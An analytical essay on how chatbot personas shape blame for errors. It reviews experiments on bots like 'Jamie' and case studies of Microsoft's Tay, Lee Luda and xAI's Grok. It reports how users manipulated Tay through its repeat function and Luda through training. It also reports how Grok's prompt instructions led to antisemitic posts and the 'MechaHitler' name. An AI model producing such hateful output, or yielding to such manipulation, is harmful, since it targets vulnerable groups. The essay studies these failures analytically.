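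Another of their experiments did measure perceived mind. In it, 251 people were told that either an algorithm or employees had caused a fault in a carmaker's cruise control. Participants saw less of a mind in the algorithm than in the employees (3.65 against 4.87 out of 7) and blamed it less (4.53 against 5.11). They also thought better of the company when the algorithm was at fault.

This experiment gives no sign that a persona protects the company by leading people to see a mind in the software and blame that instead. If blame simply moved from one to the other, the company should have suffered more when people blamed the software less, but it suffered less. The researchers did not ask separately how much people blamed the company, so they could not track the shift directly.

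The role of perceived mind is also less clear than the explanation suggests. For each extra point of perceived mind, participants blamed the source of the error 0.39 points more, and for each extra point of blame, they rated the company 0.28 points lower. Through blame, then, each extra point of perceived mind corresponds to a rating about 0.11 points lower (0.39 × 0.28). But among people who assigned equal blame, each extra point of perceived mind went with a rating 0.31 points higher. Overall, participants who saw more of a mind in the source rated the company slightly higher. Some participants may give high scores to everything, which would produce the same pattern.

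In *Sorry, Siri*, Brooks reports Srinivasan's view that a company takes a risk when it gives a program a name and personality, as Microsoft did with Tay, and should take extra care to prevent errors. This advice does not depend on why a persona changes how people judge errors.

### Does judgement follow expectations?

A single explanation might reconcile these results. A persona raises or lowers what people expect, and they then judge the agent by how far it falls short:

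gap = performance expected beforehand − performance as rated afterwards

Crolic and colleagues measured people's expectations of the bot and their later ratings of it on seven-point scales, with questions such as whether it would take action and, later, whether it had. In one experiment, 171 people expected more from Jamie (5.50) than from the plain bot (4.94), but afterwards gave the two similar ratings (3.88 and 4.09). Ratings therefore fell short of expectations by 1.62 points for Jamie and 0.85 for the plain bot. Angry people were also less willing to buy from the company after talking to Jamie (2.73) than after talking to the plain bot (3.57).

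This fits the explanation, but the gap between expectations and performance cannot account for the whole effect. Jamie fell short of expectations by more than the plain bot did among both angry and neutral people, but only the angry people became less willing to buy. Even among them, higher expectations accounted for only an estimated 0.07 points or so of the 0.84-point drop.

A further experiment was a better test because it changed expectations directly. All 302 participants read an angry story. Before the chat, half saw a warning that the bot would do its best but was "just a bot", so they should not get their hopes too high.

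| Bot | Warning | Expected performance | Gap | Rating of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 4.53 | 0.35 | 4.63 |
| Jamie | No | 5.34 | 1.63 | 3.90 |
| Plain | Yes | 3.83 | −0.14 | 4.25 |
| Jamie | Yes | 3.73 | −0.33 | 4.32 |

Without the warning, Jamie had the larger gap and the company got the lower rating, but Jamie's disadvantage disappeared once the warning was added. Crolic and colleagues conclude that companies should play down what a humanlike bot can do, at least with angry customers.

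The table also contains evidence against the explanation. If it were right, the company's average rating should have risen, because the warning reduced the average gap by more than a point, but the rating stayed at about 4.3. The warning seems to have helped Jamie and hurt the plain bot, although the plain bot's drop (from 4.63 to 4.25) could be due to chance. The plain bot without a warning got the highest rating, even though both bots with a warning did better than people expected. Telling customers not to hope for much may itself make a company look bad.

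Some other findings fit this explanation well. The Jamie persona did no harm when the bot solved the problem, and humanlike agents that worked without errors did not frustrate people. The explanation also predicts the direct effect of humanlikeness on frustration in Brendel and colleagues' 2023 study. It could account for the findings on Charles and cute assistants too, if a name raises expectations and cuteness lowers them, but testing this would require measuring those expectations.

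Other findings fit poorly:

- Sad customers preferred Jamie, although a humanlike bot presumably raised their expectations as well.
- The helper, the victim and the persecutor made the same booking error and caused similar frustration, but received very different amounts of abuse.
- Frustrated users chose milder words for a more humanlike agent. This looks more like ordinary politeness than a result of what they expected.

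In the shopping experiment, the feminine voice was the most humanlike and was rated higher after an error, although the explanation might predict harsher ratings. This result is weaker evidence against the explanation than it first seems, because every assistant corrected its mistake at once, which left little reason for disappointment.

Expectations therefore seem to matter most when an angry person needs something the agent cannot provide. In other situations, the agent's manner and the person's mood may matter more. This supports the audience view that a persona can change what counts as a failure, but the kind of expectation also matters. A persona can lead people to expect an agent to be more capable without leading them to expect it to be more polite, or the reverse.

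### Harmful and offensive replies

In most of these errors, people lost only a little time or a hypothetical camera. When a chatbot says something racist or encourages someone to hurt themselves, people may care less about its competence and more about who allowed it to happen. An apology and a $10 credit would hardly be enough, and a cute persona might make matters worse because it clashes so sharply with what the chatbot said.

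The closest evidence comes from experiments that vary what people believe about the source of an offence without giving that source a persona. In one by Srinivasan and Abi, 157 people read that an electronics company had run a charity campaign with an offensive headline about destroying "the Chinese virus", meaning Covid-19. They could then donate part of their $1.50 payment through the company. They were more lenient towards software, giving an average of 21 cents when told that algorithms had designed the advertisement and 8 cents when told that managers had.

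That leniency may not extend to chatbots. In another experiment, 310 people read that Twitter had mistakenly shown users offensive posts. Twitter's rating was 4.76 if an algorithm had chosen the posts and 4.20 if employees had. If the algorithm was described as machine learning that learned from past data, the rating was 4.21, almost the same as for employees. Language models also learn from data, so people who know this may judge them harshly whatever their persona.

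The leniency can also depend on the task. Srinivasan and Abi told 400 people that a university had wrongly rejected hundreds of Asian American applicants. When the mistake involved test scores, people rated the university higher if an algorithm had made it (4.46) than if employees had (3.99). When it involved judgements of personality, such as courage and kindness, the order reversed (3.76 for the algorithm and 4.28 for employees). Much of a companion bot's work involves similarly personal matters, so people may resent its mistakes more than those of a bot that books appointments.

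Almost everyone expects a commercial chatbot not to insult them, whether it is a formal clerk or a playful friend. If this expectation is equally strong for every persona, an offensive reply should create the same expectation gap, and the persona should make little difference to how people judge it. The exception would be a character that prepares people for rudeness, as PARRY's paranoia did. People might tolerate a crude joke from a deliberately edgy bot that would cause an outcry if it came from a bank's assistant. But they might also blame the bot's maker more, because the company chose that character.

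An experiment could test this by showing people the same offensive reply under several personas. Participants would first say how capable and decent they expected each persona to be. After reading the reply, they would rate how offensive it was and, separately, how much they blamed the system, the user and the company.

Half of the participants should see a conversation in which the user worked hard to provoke the insult, and the other half one in which the user asked an innocent question. In the first case, observers can blame the user, and a persona might affect how readily they do so. In the second, they would mainly blame either the system or its maker. A minor factual error under each persona would serve as a comparison. If cuteness made people forgive the error but not the insult, companies could not use studies of service failures to predict how the public will react to something worse.

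## What public failures of personified chatbots show

The experiments on blame mostly used minor service mistakes, but several chatbots with distinctive personas have said hateful things in public. The best-known are Microsoft's Tay in 2016, the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda in 2021 and xAI's Grok in July 2025. xAI traced Grok's failure to instructions about tone and humanlike replies. But each company combined a persona with many other design choices, so these cases are more useful for suggesting causes than for measuring their effects.

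### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, using technology from XiaoIce, its successful Chinese chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes Microsoft's description of Tay as a bot for "casual and playful conversation", with text from a team that included comedians. Tay used slang, emojis and animated images, told jokes, and promised "fun but honest comments" on people's selfies.

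eWEEK's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes the persona as a young, good-natured American woman. Neff and Nagy give its age as 18 to 24, but in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) that is the age of the intended users.

Reporters who tried Tay in its first hours found it alternately funny, rude and confusing. Users soon asked about race and politics, and some goaded it. Tay wrote that Hitler was right and that it had "only just worked out" that the Moon landings were a hoax. It repeated a white supremacist slogan when a user asked it to, and people sent it pictures to prompt inappropriate comments about Hitler. It also swore at Zoe Quinn, a game designer who campaigns against harassment. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours, reactivated it a week later and quickly shut it down again.

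Tay posted about 93,000 tweets. If it posted nearly all of them in its first 16 hours, it averaged almost 100 a minute, too many for staff to check. Neff and Nagy do not report what share of the tweets were offensive or how often attempts to provoke the bot failed, so readers cannot calculate from their study how easily Tay yielded.

### Five possible causes

Tay's persona is one of at least five possible causes of its failure, and the other four could also have affected a bot with a formal, middle-aged persona. The simplest of these four is Tay's "repeat after me" function. A bot that repeats whatever users type will post a racist slogan if a user types one, regardless of its persona.

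*Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) adds that Tay learned the phrases it repeated and could use them again. A phrase typed by one person could therefore turn up later in a reply to someone else, which connects the repeat function to another cause, learning from users. Microsoft wanted Tay to learn and expected it to improve as more people talked to it. According to eWEEK, Tay first parroted users and then began producing racially charged remarks of its own, which fits this account. But Microsoft's apology mentions only "a vulnerability" without describing it, so outsiders can't tell how many of the offensive tweets Tay copied, learned or made up.

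An organised group on the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared screenshots of conversations with Tay and explained how to use the repeat function. This probably increased the number of manipulation attempts and the share that succeeded, since newcomers could copy what had already worked. The group may have cared more about embarrassing a large company than about the persona the company had chosen.

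Anyone on Twitter could see what Tay posted, so people who succeeded in provoking it had an audience for the joke. In a private chat, only the user would have seen the reply unless they shared it.

Tay's persona could have contributed to its failure in two ways. Praise for Hitler is more startling from a cheerful young woman than from a dull customer service bot, and that contrast may have attracted pranksters. Tay's designers had also built in humour, unpredictability and what people on the project called "positions on things", so a rude or extreme reply was closer to its ordinary manner than to a customer service bot's. Both explanations are plausible, but Tay's repeat function is enough to explain why it repeated what people told it to.

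### Microsoft's account and its critics

Microsoft's first statement, emailed to eWEEK the day after the launch, blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". A day later Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published a longer apology. He wrote that Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack, but still attributed it to "a subset of people".

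Critics thought Microsoft should have foreseen Tay's failure. Quinn wrote that designers who don't ask how their product could hurt someone have failed. This objection, like Sinders's and Chiel's complaints about Tay's design and its release on Twitter, would have applied equally to a bot with a more serious persona.

If the repeat function was the vulnerability, the critics have the better argument. No company can predict every attack, but asking a bot to repeat something forbidden is one of the first things a mischievous user would try. Lee's point that developers need to learn from real users is fair, but Microsoft could have started with a smaller group or private chats.

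### Victim or threat

Neff and Nagy also studied how people on Twitter reacted. They collected 1,000 tweets by different users, posted under hashtags such as #taytweets between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They chose tweets that referred to Tay's actions and personality, read them for recurring themes, then compared their impressions.

Neff and Nagy found two broad reactions to Tay. Some people saw it as a naive, limited victim exposed to the worst of human behaviour. One cited the saying that it takes a village to raise a child, and said Tay showed what happens when the village is Twitter. Others blamed millennials for ruining Tay, although Microsoft had designed it to talk like a millennial. People with the second reaction saw Tay as a threat. They compared it to Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, or suspected it was part of a plan to manipulate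 people. Neff and Nagy do not say how many tweets expressed each view.

A naive young persona could favour the first reaction. People often excuse a young person who repeats what bad company has taught her, and Tay's slang and eagerness made it resemble such a person. A bot presented as an experienced lawyer might have seemed to know better. Apparent youth could also have lowered people's expectations, which may be one reason customers forgave a cute assistant more readily.

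The tweets cannot prove this. Neff and Nagy looked for comments on Tay's personality, so they were less likely to include people who ignored it and blamed the software. Everyone in the sample had also encountered the same persona, and some saw Tay as a threat rather than a victim.

Tay also seemed childlike because it was new and learned from what people told it. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* calls it a "newborn AI child", a description that would also suit a new bot with a middle-aged persona. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show people the same offensive tweets from a bot described as either young or middle-aged, and as either learning from users or following fixed rules.

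### XiaoIce, an imperfect comparison

XiaoIce is the closest thing to a control for Tay, because it used similar code and had a playful, young, female persona. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, report that it had attracted over 660 million users since its launch in China in 2014. On the messaging service WeChat, its persona was an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny.

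Microsoft's designers made XiaoIce a young woman because most of the people they had labelled as having a "desired" persona were young women. They had analysed conversations by millions of people and based the labels partly on checks for inappropriate requests, swearing and bullying.

This may be a sensible way to find a polite character to imitate, but it doesn't show that people will be polite to her, or that young women behaved better than other users. If 60% of all the people in the data were young women, we would expect them to make up 60% of the well-behaved ones even if their behaviour was no better than average. Zhou and colleagues do not give young women's share of all the people in the data alongside this finding.

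XiaoIce's personality also differed from Tay's. Its designers wanted it to be witty only when appropriate, and to respond sensibly to sensitive questions before moving to a more comfortable topic. In Li and colleagues' experiment, changing the subject was the response that reduced repeated offensive remarks. In *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, Shum, He and Li (2018) argue that a consistent personality helps users form the right expectations, but they list inconsistent personality in long conversations as one of XiaoIce's main limitations. XiaoIce's success therefore doesn't prove that a stable character protects a bot.

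The two bots' circumstances differed even more. XiaoIce talked to people on Chinese networks that were less public than Twitter. Microsoft also confirmed to Lui (2016), in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*, that it filtered what XiaoIce would discuss, but did not say which topics. We therefore cannot tell from the comparison whether the filters, the platform, the users or the gentler character protected XiaoIce.

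Whether a chatbot's reply counts as a failure depends on the audience as well as the persona. In 2017, XiaoIce disappeared from the messaging service QQ after reportedly telling users that its "China dream was to go to America". Taipei Times (2017) reports that BabyQ, a bot from another company, disappeared at the same time after answering "no" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Few people in the United States would have called either reply a failure.

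### Lee Luda

In December 2020, the Seoul startup Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female university student. The Korea Times (2021) reports that its casual, playful conversation attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers.

Scatter Lab built Luda from real conversations. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* reports more than 10 billion messages, while The Korea Times reports 100 billion, written by couples. The same messages that made Luda sound like a young woman could also have taught it the writers' prejudices. This fits the system view that conduct comes with the character. But private messages between middle-aged managers might contain just as much prejudice, so the source of the data may matter more than the persona's age and gender.

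Luda told one user that it "really hates" lesbians, and it used a racial slur for Black people, according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021). It also said it hated trans people when a user asked about them. That answer suggests that a plain question could be enough to draw a hateful response, without pressure or trickery.

Other reports attribute more of Luda's behaviour to its users. One in the AI Incident Database says that a personalisation feature let users train Luda, and that some reportedly trained it to produce hate speech. DW describes the bot as "effectively hijacked by users". A screenshot of a hateful answer doesn't show whether the user manipulated Luda unless it includes what the user had typed earlier. The answer was a case of yielding if the user had spent days teaching Luda to hate; otherwise, the bot failed without anyone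 manipulating it.

The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021) describes many complaints about Luda. Scatter Lab then suspended the service on 11 January 2021, about three weeks after the launch. The company apologised and said, in a statement that Input quotes, that the remarks did not reflect its thoughts. It promised to bring Luda back after an upgrade to prevent hate speech. The government also began investigating how the company had used personal data.

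As with Tay, people disagreed about whom to blame. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, they debated whether the company should have filtered Luda's replies or whether the people who misused it were responsible. Lee Jae-woong, former head of the car-sharing company Socar, argued that Scatter Lab should have taken precautions against hate speech before launch. These reports do not show whether Luda's persona made anyone more inclined to blame the users.

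### Grok's instructions

Grok's persona depended more on its manner than on an age or gender. Creative Bloq's *Sorry Elon, your AI chatbot is the opposite of "based"* reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, said in 2023 that the chatbot was "designed to have a little humor". BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke* describes a training document that told the workers who rated Grok's answers to prefer witty and humorous ones. Users on X, formerly Twitter, can tag Grok in a conversation, and it replies in public.

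*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the first weekend of July 2025 to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, an account using the name Cindy Steinberg insulted children who had died in a flood in Texas. Grok responded with antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the "problem", Grok named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

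Musk first said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", which The Irish Times (2025) connected to sycophancy in other chatbots. Musk later blamed "a system prompt regression", which he said had let people manipulate the bot (PC Gamer). Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025) notes that others blamed the hateful internet culture Grok had been trained on.

A few days after the posts, xAI apologised and gave a more specific explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update had accidentally restored some old instructions for 16 hours. xAI ran tests called ablations, in which engineers remove parts of a system one at a time to find out what each part does, and identified three instructions as the cause:

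1. Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
2. It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
3. It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contained.

xAI said these instructions led Grok to ignore its core values to be engaging, and to reinforce hateful views users had already expressed in a thread. It said the instruction on tone in particular made Grok follow earlier posts when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

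Only the first and third instructions give Grok something like a character of its own. The second tells it to copy the tone it finds, so it would be hostile in a hostile thread. Shah and colleagues suggested that a detailed character helps a model hold its position, and this instruction did roughly the opposite. xAI's explanation is therefore good evidence that instructions about manner can weaken safeguards, but weaker evidence that humanlikeness does. The third instruction also combines sounding human with being engaging, and either could have weakened the safeguards.

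### Checking xAI's explanation

The timing of the posts fits that of the update, which went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Czopek reports that Grok began describing its earlier posts as an unacceptable error about 16 hours later, at around 3 p.m. Pacific time (6 p.m. on the US east coast). Grok had been sarcastic since 2023, so its usual humour cannot explain why the worst posts appeared on one particular day.

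But timing alone does not show that the three instructions were the cause. xAI had changed the published prompt only days earlier, and the Steinberg post gave Grok an inflammatory thread to respond to. Grok had also failed earlier, in May 2025, when it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that told Grok how to answer on a political topic. That failure seems to have come from an instruction about content, and not to have depended on Grok's manner.

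Outsiders can't fully check the explanation either. Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about offending people does not appear in xAI's published prompt history. This fits the company's statement that the sentence came from separate, outdated code, but it means nobody outside xAI could have spotted it. The passages of the apology that Engadget quotes also give no results from the ablations, such as how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each instruction.

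The historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*, quotes him calling the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified". Engadget also reports that some of Grok's Nazi references were unprompted. This seriously weakens Musk's claim that Grok was too compliant, since there was no request to comply with. It weakens xAI's explanation less, because a bot that copies the tone of a thread could turn hateful in an extremist one without being asked. Both explanations would struggle to account for an unprompted remark of this kind in a harmless thread.

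*The New York Times* made a more systematic comparison by asking Grok the same questions under successive versions of its instructions. The Decoder reports that xAI's updates had moved the answers to the political right on more than half of the questions by 11 July. A few lines of instructions can clearly change what Grok says. However, the comparison measured political slant rather than hate speech, and the instructions concerned opinions more than personality. xAI also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, so the new model could account for part of the change unless the newspaper kept using the old one.

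### What xAI changed

xAI froze Grok's account on X on the evening of 8 July, although people could still talk to the bot privately, as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reports. It then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published a new prompt.

Soon after, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet, found jokes about the earlier episode and answered "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) reports that xAI fixed this by telling Grok to rely on its existing identity rather than outside sources about itself. A gap in the persona caused this failure, and a more complete character could have prevented it.

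The persona also became part of the company's response. xAI published its apology on Grok's account, and Grok then told users that the old code had turned it into "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". This explanation presents the bot as a victim, as some people had seen Tay. Readers who accept it might blame Grok less and trolls more. Others might resent xAI for making excuses through its product. Nobody has measured which reaction was more common.

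### The cases and the four views

The table gives the strongest evidence for each view from these cases, along with another way to explain it.

| View | Evidence that fits | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| User view | People set out to corrupt Tay and reportedly trained Luda to produce hate speech | Both bots were new, popular and open to teaching |
| System view | xAI traced Grok's posts to instructions on bluntness, tone and humanlike replies | The published prompt had changed days earlier, and the thread was already inflammatory |
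| Minor-factor view | XiaoIce was young, female and playful but avoided Tay's fate, while Grok failed without being presented as young or female | XiaoIce's character was gentler than Tay's, and Grok's was deliberately provocative |
| Audience view | Some people saw the naive Tay as a victim | Tay learned from users, so people could blame them whatever its persona |

The minor-factor view is strongest for Tay, because the repeat function and the choice of platform can explain so much of its failure. An expert quoted in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) says of both Tay and Grok that access to live information from the internet adds to the risk. The system view is stronger for Grok because, if xAI's explanation is correct, a few sentences about the chatbot's manner were enough to undo safeguards that had worked better the day before,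 with the same model on the same platform.

We can't tell from these cases how much difference the persona made, because there was no otherwise identical bot with a different persona. Looking only at famous failures is also misleading. Suppose companies launch 100 playful bots and 20 formal ones, and 3% of each kind fail publicly. We would expect about three scandals involving playful bots and fewer than one involving a formal bot, although both kinds are equally safe. Journalists may also find hateful remarks more newsworthy from a bot with a student persona than from a booking system, which would widen the gap.

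A fair test of persona in a bot like Tay would be hard to run. Microsoft could have released a playful version and a formal one, but each would have needed its own memory, because if both learned from the same conversations, a slogan taught to one would soon appear in the other. Pranksters could also all choose the same public account. To prevent that, the company would have to assign each user to a version at random and use private chats, and would then learn little about behaviour in front of an audience.

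Testing Grok's instructions would be much easier. xAI could run the same model many times on each thread from 8 July, removing one instruction at a time. Its own ablations may have come close to this. If the company published the rates of hateful replies, outsiders could compare the effect of telling Grok to copy a user's tone with that of telling it to sound human.
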